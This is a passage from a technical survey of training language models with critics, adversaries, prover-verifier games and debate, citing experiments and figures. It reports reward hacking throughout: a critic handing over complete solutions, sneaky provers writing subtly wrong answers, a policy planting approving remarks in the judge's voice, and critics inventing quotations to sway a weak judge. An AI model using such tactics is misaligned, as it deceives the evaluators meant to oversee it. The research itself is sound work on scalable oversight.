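| Co-trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The difference of 0.008 is well within the variation between runs, but the two policies reached similar scores in different ways. The policy trained against the frozen critic removed slightly more false claims and also lost almost two correct ones per biography, while the policy trained against the co-trained critic gained almost two correct ones.

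FactScore measures precision, so a policy can raise it by leaving out anything uncertain. A biography with one correct claim and nothing else scores 1.0. The co-trained critic's policy made 3.8 more correct claims and 1.1 more false ones per biography than the frozen critic's policy. About 78% of these additional claims were correct, which is below either policy's average, so including them lowers FactScore even though they add information. Whether they improve the biography depends on how many correct claims a reader thinks it takes to make up for a false one. The co-trained critic's policy is better if the number is three, and the frozen critic's policy is better if it is four.

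By the same calculation, the co-trained critic looks better than exhaustive checking. With Qwen3-8B, the FactTune-FS biographies contained 0.8 more correct claims and 0.8 more false ones, so about half of their extra claims were wrong.

*RLAC* describes the frozen critic's result as inflated precision, but its own objective has the same weakness. Each additional claim is another chance to fail, and the critic can't dispute what the biography leaves out. Vague sentences aren't penalized either. The instruction to write eight sentences limits how much the policy can omit. A task without a set length would need a completeness requirement that the validator can check.

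### Critics rewarded for helping

A critic that earns reward when the policy improves is no longer a learned adversary. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train such a critic alongside the policy with a method called ECHO. The policy first attempts a task, such as buying a suitable product in a simulated web shop, and receives a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight different diagnoses. The policy then tries again once with each diagnosis and receives a new score $s_r$ each time. The policy's reward is $s_r$, and the critic's is

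$$\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta},\qquad \eta=0.1.$$

The logarithm rewards improvements more near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.9 to 0.95 gives the critic a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 gives 0.05. GRPO removes part of this effect, because all eight diagnoses in a group share the same $s_o$, which cancels when each reward is compared with the group's average. The logarithm still changes the spacing of rewards within a group. If three retries score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 accounts for 20% of the range in plain scores but 39% in the critic's rewards. Replacing the logarithm with the plain difference $s_r-s_o$ lowered Qwen3-4B's results by 3.3 points in the web shop and 4.3 points in a set of simulated science experiments.

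Li and colleagues compared ECHO with ordinary GRPO and with a frozen critic. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | Co-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch (questions that need a search) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

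The frozen critic did worse than no critic on ALFWorld and SciWorld. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it did worse only on SciWorld, again by about ten points. Evasion cannot explain this, because the policy has no incentive to evade a critic whose advice raises its score. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's mistakes changing during training. They had another language model diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and found that the most common causes of failure changed. Advice suited to early mistakes can distract a policy that now makes different ones.

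In ECHO, both models' rewards rise with the score of the retry, so the models don't work against each other as the players do in the xy game. But if the scorer overrates certain answers, the critic earns reward by recommending them and the policy earns reward by following the advice. An RLAC critic would earn reward for exposing the flaw in such an answer, provided the validator can recognise it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a flawed scorer, but their benchmarks use each environment's official scoring rules and so hardly test it.

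### When advice becomes the answer

A critic rewarded for the policy's success can earn its reward by doing the task itself. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, saw this happen with Caddie, a method that trains the critic while the policy stays frozen. Training interrupts the policy at a random step of a task, and the critic writes 16 pieces of advice. The policy continues from that step once with each piece, and the critic gets a reward of 1 for each piece that leads to eventual success.

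The method worked well on tasks that require outside information. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several passages, and the policy had to search 20 supplied passages. Its success rate was 21.6% without a critic, 23.3% with an untrained critic and 46.9% with a trained one. On ALFWorld, the trained critic raised success from 23.8% to 49.7%, while the untrained critic lowered it to 20.2%.

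In step-by-step mathematics, however, the critic began after a few hundred training steps to write more and more complete solutions for the policy to copy. The reward makes writing solutions the best strategy. Suppose the critic writes four pieces of advice on a problem and the policy tries each one several times. Two are general hints that lead to success 70% of the time. The other two are complete solutions, one correct and one wrong, and the policy copies both. The average rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.6 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.37, each hint gets an advantage of 0.27, the correct solution 1.09 and the wrong one −1.63. Training therefore favours the correct solution about four times as strongly as a hint and discourages wrong solutions, which teaches the critic to solve problems instead of giving advice.

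Success rates still rise when this happens, so they can't be used to detect the problem. The critic's skill is then specific to the task, and Polezhaev and colleagues expect it to transfer poorly to other tasks. If the policy were training too, it would have an incentive to copy solutions instead of learning to find them. An RLAC critic gets no reward when the policy succeeds, so it has no incentive to supply solutions or to explain how to correct the flaw it finds.

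A critic that gives real advice can help a policy it never trained with. The MuSiQue critic, trained with a 4-billion-parameter policy, raised the success rate of the much larger Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%. It helped the original policy less after that policy had itself trained on the task. Training raised the policy's success rate to 49.7%, and the old critic added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved policy added 13.9. An older critic isn't always worse, since on a version of the task that uses Wikipedia searches, the old critic added 4.8 points and the new one added 3.7.

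When a task needs outside information, the critic has more difficulty solving it alone, but may still be able to. The MuSiQue critic's instructions forbade it to answer the question. Yet in two examples from a different web-search task, the trained critic gave the policy the exact title to submit. The policy had already found both titles, so the advice effectively told it to stop searching. The critic would have earned the same reward if it had known the titles itself and the policy had found nothing.

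## What is gained by training a second policy to produce convincing wrong answers?

A second policy trained to write convincing wrong answers can expose a verifier to mistakes the task policy hasn't made yet, whereas a critic can only point out mistakes the task policy has already made. Developers label these answers as wrong and use them as learned negative examples, training the verifier to reject them, ideally before the task policy learns the same tricks.

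A verifier needs to be trained on more than ordinary mistakes, because optimising a policy against it amplifies the rare mistakes it misses. Suppose a verifier gives correct answers a score of 1 and wrong answers 0, except for wrong answers with one particular flaw, which also get 1. On a hard problem, the starting model writes a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts and an answer with this flaw once in 1,000. The verifier is therefore 99.9% accurate on the starting model's answers. But training a task policy against it with a KL penalty of weight $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of every accepted answer, relative to rejected ones, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At the optimum, the policy writes an answer with the flaw 87% of the time and a correct answer only 9% of the time. An adversary rewarded for high-scoring wrong answers would be trained directly towards this flaw, and the verifier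 could then learn to reject it.

### The verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a game. A verifier with limited abilities answers a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether an image contains a blue plus sign. A more capable model, the prover, sees the same input and sends the verifier a message. The verifier's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the right answer. The prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the right answer is. The prover therefore acts as a task policy when the right answer is yes and as a learned adversary when it is no.

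In the plus-sign task, a good solution is for the prover to send coordinates and the verifier to check only that part of the image. If the image contains a plus sign, the prover does best to send its location. The verifier's rule is complete because this always convinces the verifier, and sound because no coordinates can convince it when there is no plus sign.

Not every version of the game has this solution as its equilibrium. The result depends on which player first commits to a strategy, meaning a rule for responding to any input, and on when the players learn the input and its correct answer. Anil and colleagues analyse all eight possible orders:

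| Order | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before the input is known (two orders) | The rule is complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, before the input is known | The rule may be complete and sound, or the verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then the input appears | The prover sends useless messages |
| Verifier learns the input before it commits (four orders) | The verifier outputs the known answer and learns no general rule |

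The prover shouldn't commit first, because it then has an incentive to send uninformative messages. Suppose half the inputs are yes and the verifier can't solve the problem alone. If the messages contain no information, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, which gives the prover a loss of 0.69. If the messages instead let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, the prover's average loss is 1.20, because a confident "no" raises its loss by more than a confident "yes" lowers it.

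If the verifier commits to a rule first, the prover will exploit any weakness in it, so the verifier's best choice is a complete and sound rule, if it can represent one. This is a Stackelberg game with the verifier as leader, unlike the robust control games in which the task policy leads. If both players commit at the same time, they can get stuck in an equilibrium where the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, since neither gains by changing alone.

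Anil and colleagues also trained such verifiers on two algorithmic tasks. The verifiers remained reliable even when the researchers froze them and optimised messages directly to convince them. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the idea to school mathematics, aiming for solutions that are legible, meaning clear and easy to check. One large language model from the GPT-4 family plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover, which is the task policy, should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover, which is the adversary, should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In the main experiment, the verifier is a small model with a thousandth of the larger model's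 pretraining compute.

Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct ($z^+$) and one wrong ($z^-$). Training raises $\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)$, where $V$ is the verifier's score. The solutions come from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The large model also starts from its original weights. PPO trains it in both roles, chosen at random for each problem, against the new verifier.

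Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds, and it works like a discriminator's replay buffer. The verifier learns about new attacks a round after they appear, whereas the leader in the theory would anticipate them.

The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one and on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the average score of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

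| Verifier's score | Answer fits the role | Answer doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | $V'$ | $-V'$ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

An answer fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. This reward departs from the theory, in which an answer that fits its role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the raw verifier score to answers that fit the role and −2 to all others. It worked less well, possibly because the two roles quickly developed different styles, which lets a verifier tell their solutions apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

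To measure this, a very small model was trained to predict which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. With the reward closer to the theory, it stayed accurate throughout training. Learned negative examples are therefore most useful when they differ from correct answers only in the mistake.

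The sneaky solutions became more subtle over time. One from an early round discussed what the word "lemonade" implies about the person selling it. A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gave 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counted four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly from that error.

### Robust verifiers and human readers

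To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new adversaries that had no helpful role and shared no weights with the task policy. These adversaries needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. From the second round on, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three types of attack for 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of them until the fifth and last round. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test of soundness.

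The verifier can be too small or too large. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because an adversary of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

Difficult negative examples can also come from a policy that isn't a dedicated adversary. In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a single policy to maximise the verifier's score, with no reward for being right or wrong. They stopped each round when the policy's accuracy fell below 20% and added both its correct and its wrong solutions to the verifier's training data. Over the rounds, the policy generally took longer to exploit the verifier. But the verifier only sometimes became more resistant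 to sneaky adversaries, and people didn't become significantly better at judging the policy's solutions.

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The analysis left out four whose results were no better than chance. Training for correct answers alone made the solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With the prover-verifier game, they judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

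The contractors also became worse at judging sneaky solutions, which suggests that tricks that fool a small verifier also fool people. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline.

### Separating solving from explaining

The task policy lost accuracy in becoming more legible, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a policy trained only to be correct. A policy that must solve a problem in a form a small model can check may have to give up methods that work better.

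Kim and Lee split the task policy into a solver and a translator. They train the solver only to produce correct answers, then freeze it. The translator rewrites each solution for the verifier and must keep the solver's final answer. The adversary is a sneaky translator that writes a convincing case for a wrong answer. It receives the true answer so that it can avoid it without solving the problem.

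They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The separation removes almost all of the accuracy loss, but mostly by design, since a translator that always keeps the solver's answer has the solver's accuracy, and this one kept it 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better structured, but didn't test whether people find them easier to check. They also acknowledge that the low score in their ordinary game could have another main cause, which is that the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

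A faithful translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. To discourage it from making them convincing, the reward becomes $-v'$ when the verifier's score is above average, where $v'$ is the score standardised across four translations and so can't exceed about 1.7. But a below-average score carries a flat 2-point penalty. The translator therefore still earns more when its defence of a wrong answer scores above average, and the verifier has to be good enough to reject that defence.

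### Inserting errors into single steps

Juneja and colleagues set up a game between a process reward model and an adversary, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B. The adversary learns to rewrite single correct steps from solutions in the MATH dataset as negative examples. The reward model trains on equal numbers of correct and rewritten steps, including some rewritten by earlier versions of the adversary.

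One of the problems involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, depending on whether the result is odd or even. Early in training, the adversary miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly calculated the probability of rolling a 2 in each case (1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one) but averaged the two without weighting them, which gave 1/4. An even roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct weighted average is 2/9.

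Juneja and colleagues then used the reward model to guide other language models, which could sample up to five candidates for each step. The main comparison is with ReST-MCTS, which generates its training data by searching through possible solutions. These scores are averages over four language models, calculated from the individual results:

| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
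| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% |

The average gain computed from the individual results is 2.3 points. Juneja and colleagues report 3.4, but some of their printed averages don't match those results. Adversarial training helped on four of the five benchmarks but not on MATH500, which resembles the training data. One would expect this pattern if the adversary exposes the reward model to errors that are rare in ordinary data.

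The reward model also worked as a training signal. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on three rewards. The model's MATH500 accuracy was 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers, 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS reward model and 86.8% with the adversarially trained one. On JEEBench, the figures were 48.2%, 51.6% and 58.6%.

The adversary's ability limits what the reward model learns. The reward model repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, for example by using the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their adversary struggles to write such errors. A larger adversary may help. Increasing the size of both models from 8 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy by about 3.8 points, and enlarging the adversary contributed more than enlarging the reward model.

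### Hallucination Self-Play

Errors are harder to confirm outside mathematics. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a verifier, which they call a detector, to find claims that a supplied document doesn't support. The adversary starts from the same base model. Given a question and a document, it writes an answer with an unsupported claim.

The adversary's reward favours hallucinations that are difficult but not impossible to detect. The detector examines each answer ten times, and $a$ is the fraction of attempts in which it flags a hallucination. The adversary receives a reward of $1-a$, or 0 if the detector never flags one. An answer that the detector catches once in ten attempts receives 0.9. After training the adversary, Yang and colleagues freeze it and train the detector on its answers, mixed with faithful answers from the base model.

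The adversary could exploit this reward by writing faithful answers, since one that the detector wrongly flags once in ten attempts also earns 0.9. The adversary therefore gets a reward only if its text omits the correct answer or names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document. Refusals and empty answers could meet the first condition without containing a hallucination, so they earn −1.

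Yang and colleagues removed the checks in one experiment and read ten of the resulting answers. None contained a hallucination, whereas nine out of ten did with the full method. Ten answers are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is large enough to show that the checks matter.

They also tested whether the adversary needs training at all. In a control experiment, the base model wrote the hallucinations without any training, while the detector got the same total amount of reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over the 11 tasks in LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for detecting unsupported claims, with Qwen3-4B as the base model:

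| Adversary | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Never trained | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Training the adversary helped most clearly in the second round, when further training on an untrained adversary's hallucinations made the detector much worse. But developers could avoid that decline by stopping after the first round, when the detector scored 83.3. With a trained adversary, the detector scored only 1.1 points higher than that after two rounds.

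Self-play also helped on tasks that the adversary never saw. The adversary trained only on question answering, but the largest gain on another benchmark, RAGTruth, was on texts written from structured data. On those texts, Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81.4 after three rounds of self-play, compared with 72.2 after reinforcement learning on human labels. Across all three RAGTruth tasks, the self-play detector found more of the hallucinations than the one trained on human labels (72.4% versus 63.1%), but its precision was slightly lower (77.2% versus 79.6%).

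### Who decides that an answer is wrong?

A verifier can only learn from a convincing wrong answer if something other than the verifier labels it as wrong. Each method takes this label from a different source:

| Method | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Known final answer |
| Kim and Lee | Known final answer |
| Juneja and colleagues | Comparison with a correct reference step |
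| Yang and colleagues | Known answer to the question, or a check for new names |

Yang and colleagues describe their method as self-play without external supervision, but the known answers come from an existing dataset of questions.

An adversary makes labelling errors more harmful because its training rewards exploiting them. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the program that labels answers doesn't treat "one half" as equal to 0.5. If the adversary writes a correct solution that ends in "one half", the program labels it wrong, but the verifier accepts it 95% of the time, compared with 10% for a real mistake. The adversary therefore learns to write correct answers in this form, and the verifier learns to reject them. In ordinary data, the same error would affect only the few answers that happen to use those words.

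Restricting what the adversary may write reduces the risk of labeling a correct step as wrong. Juneja and colleagues require each rewritten step to stay close to the reference in length, wording and meaning, then look for an error using algebra, test values and unit checks. Small edits are easier to label than new solutions, but the reward model sees fewer kinds of mistake. The label could still be wrong, because a step can differ from the reference without being an error. For example, it might correctly give the probability of an even roll where the reference gives that of an odd one.

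Labels based on the final answer have a different weakness, because they mark a solution correct even if it reaches the right number through invalid reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learns to accept such solutions. Kim and Lee's translator has to preserve the solver's answer but not its reasoning, so its explanation doesn't necessarily show how the solver found the answer.

Known answers are also necessary when the adversary tries to persuade the task policy itself. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li et al., 2025), the policy solves a mathematics problem and then responds to a critique. If the solution is correct, a misleading critic invents an error and earns a reward of 1 if the policy switches to a wrong answer. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic earns 1 if the policy corrects it. Assigning the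 right critic and scoring the result both require the known answer. The policy doesn't know which critic it faces, so it has to check the criticism. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.4% to 51.7%.

For tasks where nobody knows the answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on problems with known answers and hoping that legibility carries over. They trained on only one dataset and didn't test whether it does. Debate, in which a judge compares opposing arguments, is another option when the answers aren't known.

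## What happens when a weaker model judges between policy and critic?

Debate can train a task policy on questions whose answers nobody knows, because a judge decides which side wins. If the judge is fooled, training rewards either the task policy for a wrong answer or the critic for a false objection to a correct one. In *RLAC*, by contrast, a validator looks up the disputed fact, so the critic gets no reward for a false objection, however persuasive.

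Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a zero-sum training game in which AI systems argue before a judge. The hope is that a debater with a reason to look for flaws will explain some that a less capable judge would miss. An early attempt to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first such improvement. Its debaters defended assigned answers to questions about a text, and half of those answers were wrong. The study therefore measured how well the judge chose between answers, and left open whether debate can teach a policy to give better ones.

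### When a false objection pays

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the task policy's answers are correct. After reading the critique, the judge rejects a fraction $h$ of the wrong answers and a fraction $f$ of the correct ones. A correct answer then earns $1-f$ on average and a wrong one $1-h$, so the policy gains $h-f$ by being correct. The critic's average reward is

$$(1-p)\,h+p\,f.$$

With a reliable validator, $f$ is zero, so the critic can increase its reward only by raising $h$, which also strengthens the policy's incentive to be correct. With a judge, the critic can also increase its reward by raising $f$. If half the answers are correct, an extra percentage point of $f$ adds as much to the critic's reward as a point of $h$. If 75% are correct, it adds three times as much, so the critic gains more from false objections as the policy improves.

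For example, suppose the judge alone rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, a gap of 0.5. A critic that raises these figures to 90% and 20% widens the gap to 0.7. A critic that raises them to 98% and 95% receives much more reward but shrinks the gap to 0.03, which leaves the policy almost no incentive to answer correctly.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model scores the policy's answers without input from a critic. The task was competition mathematics, and every problem had a known answer. Kenton and colleagues used these answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

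The task policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run. Developers would also have a weaker model judging a stronger one if they used one generation of models to train the next.

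Each debate has three steps:

1. The task policy reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, and the policy's reward $r$ is the fraction of verdicts in its favour. The critic receives $1-r$.

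If six of the eight verdicts favour the policy, the policy gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The game is constant-sum, apart from penalties for badly formatted or overlong responses. One network plays both roles with different prompts. For each problem, the training procedure picks a role at random, samples several responses from that role and continues the game from each response to a verdict. About half of every batch therefore trains the policy and half trains the critic.

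These are the highest accuracies on problems outside the training set:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and co-trained critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

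The difference after the peak matters more, because developers who lack known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. Accuracy declined without a critic while the reward kept rising, but it levelled off near its peak when there was one.

### How the judge lost track of the truth

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts carry no information. If $a$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the MCC can be written in terms of the gap $h-f$:

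$$\mathrm{MCC}=(h-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{a\,(1-a)}}.$$

Suppose 70% of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.61 and the policy's average reward is 0.72. If the policy then learns to make the judge accept 98% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.18, although the policy solves no more problems. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

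The policy trained without a critic learned to write approving comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's visible explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in order, each landing on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task was to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The policy's solution assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, which leaves $2^7=128$ possibilities for which of letters 1 to 7 remain. But letter 9 may already be typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining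 letters, so the correct total is 704. The solution included remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge could follow the logic, and the judge accepted the answer of 128.

A policy can fool a judge even when the judge is not the weaker model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against frozen judges, without a critic. When a 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Across 12 policy-judge pairs, judges that started out better at recognising correct answers tended to be fooled less. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so this experiment hardly tests Kenton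 and colleagues' claim that hacking worsens when the judge is the weaker model.

### Keeping the critic in check

Kenton and colleagues needed several measures to make debate work, including a limit on length. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the policy's accuracy collapsed in such runs. When the critic wins whether or not the answer is right, the gap $h-f$ disappears and the policy has nothing to learn from.

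The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The critic's private reasoning was not limited. Accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, although the policy's accuracy remained stable. A short critique also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

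Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can adapt its argument to a finished solution, while the policy has to write a solution that will withstand any critique. They accept some dishonesty from the critic because developers would deploy only the policy's first answer and discard the critic, but they regard the critic's crude attempts to sway the judge as a weakness of the method.

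Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic usually loses its reward when it confirms a solution, and by late training it rarely did so. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

Some late critiques were useful. In one debate, the policy had to minimise an expression whose variables were the roots of a cubic equation. It used a boundary value at which the equation has only one real root, although the problem requires three. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic raised a spurious objection to a correct solution about a geometric sequence. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

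The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary runs, training with a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one. Freezing *RLAC*'s critic likewise made it less able to find errors. Allowing ties didn't help either, although it did in RARO, where the discriminator itself gave the verdict. When the critic was removed and the judge chose between two of the policy's solutions, the policy learned to hack the judge even faster.

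The last measure was a learning rate a quarter of the rate used in training without a critic. A policy that changes more slowly may take longer to learn to fool the judge, and Kenton and colleagues report no run without a critic at the lower rate, so slower learning could explain some of the stability. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since accuracy under debate levelled off by about 40% of the run and held for the rest.

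### A test for cycling

The win rate can stay stable while the policy and critic cycle through the same strategies. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues played versions of each against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. Against a fixed critic, later versions of the policy won more often until about 40% of the way through the run. Against a fixed policy, later critics won more often until about 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently, but they saw no clear cycling.

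In a slow rock-paper-scissors cycle, each new version would beat the opponent it had just trained against, so this kind of progress would continue throughout the run. The test could still miss a cycle that completes within 5% of the run. It also doesn't measure exploitability, because a critic trained from scratch against the final policy might find weaknesses the original critic missed.

### Bluffing a weaker judge

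In a second experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debate. In response, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, often in capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge.

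A critic still helped protect the weaker judge, and a rebuttal from the policy helped further. With the rebuttal, the policy nearly matched its accuracy under the stronger judge with a critique alone. The weaker judge paid more attention to mathematical details, although the policy's rebuttals also contained text in capital letters and accusations against the critic. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

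A policy can also improve while a critic misleads the weak judge. In one run, the prompts told the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The policy soon learned to ignore its instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept making up errors and the judge kept accepting them, which lowered the judge's MCC, but the policy still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

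A critic may recognise errors but be unable to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic, on solutions from a frozen model to problems with known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect with reasonable accuracy. When its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its first assessment.

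The rules make persuasion harder because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning. A critic can expose a real gap in a solution that still reaches the right number. To give the correct verdict, the judge then has to work out the answer itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Rising accuracy with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment with a less favourable result, in which Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge. The policy's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and this got worse during training.

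These two results are compatible because the policy can improve as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under harsher critiques, only 30% and 10%. If 70% of the answers are correct, the judge's MCC falls from 0.39 to 0.21. A correct answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still favors correct answers. But this difference could become too small to distinguish from noise in the verdicts.

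Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the policy, which could already solve most problems in the dataset, and the judge could already assess most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. An easy task could also make false critiques more attractive, since the critic has few wrong answers left to expose as $p$ approaches 1. This explanation remains untested because the models and training methods also differed, and no experiment has varied difficulty alone.

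A more elaborate game doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. In prover–estimator debate, one player makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. Theorists designed the game to make persuasive but hard-to-check arguments less effective. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play it with rewards that closely followed the theory. Training still led to strategies that exploited the estimator, or to equilibria in which the arguments carried no information.

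### Is it worth training the critic?

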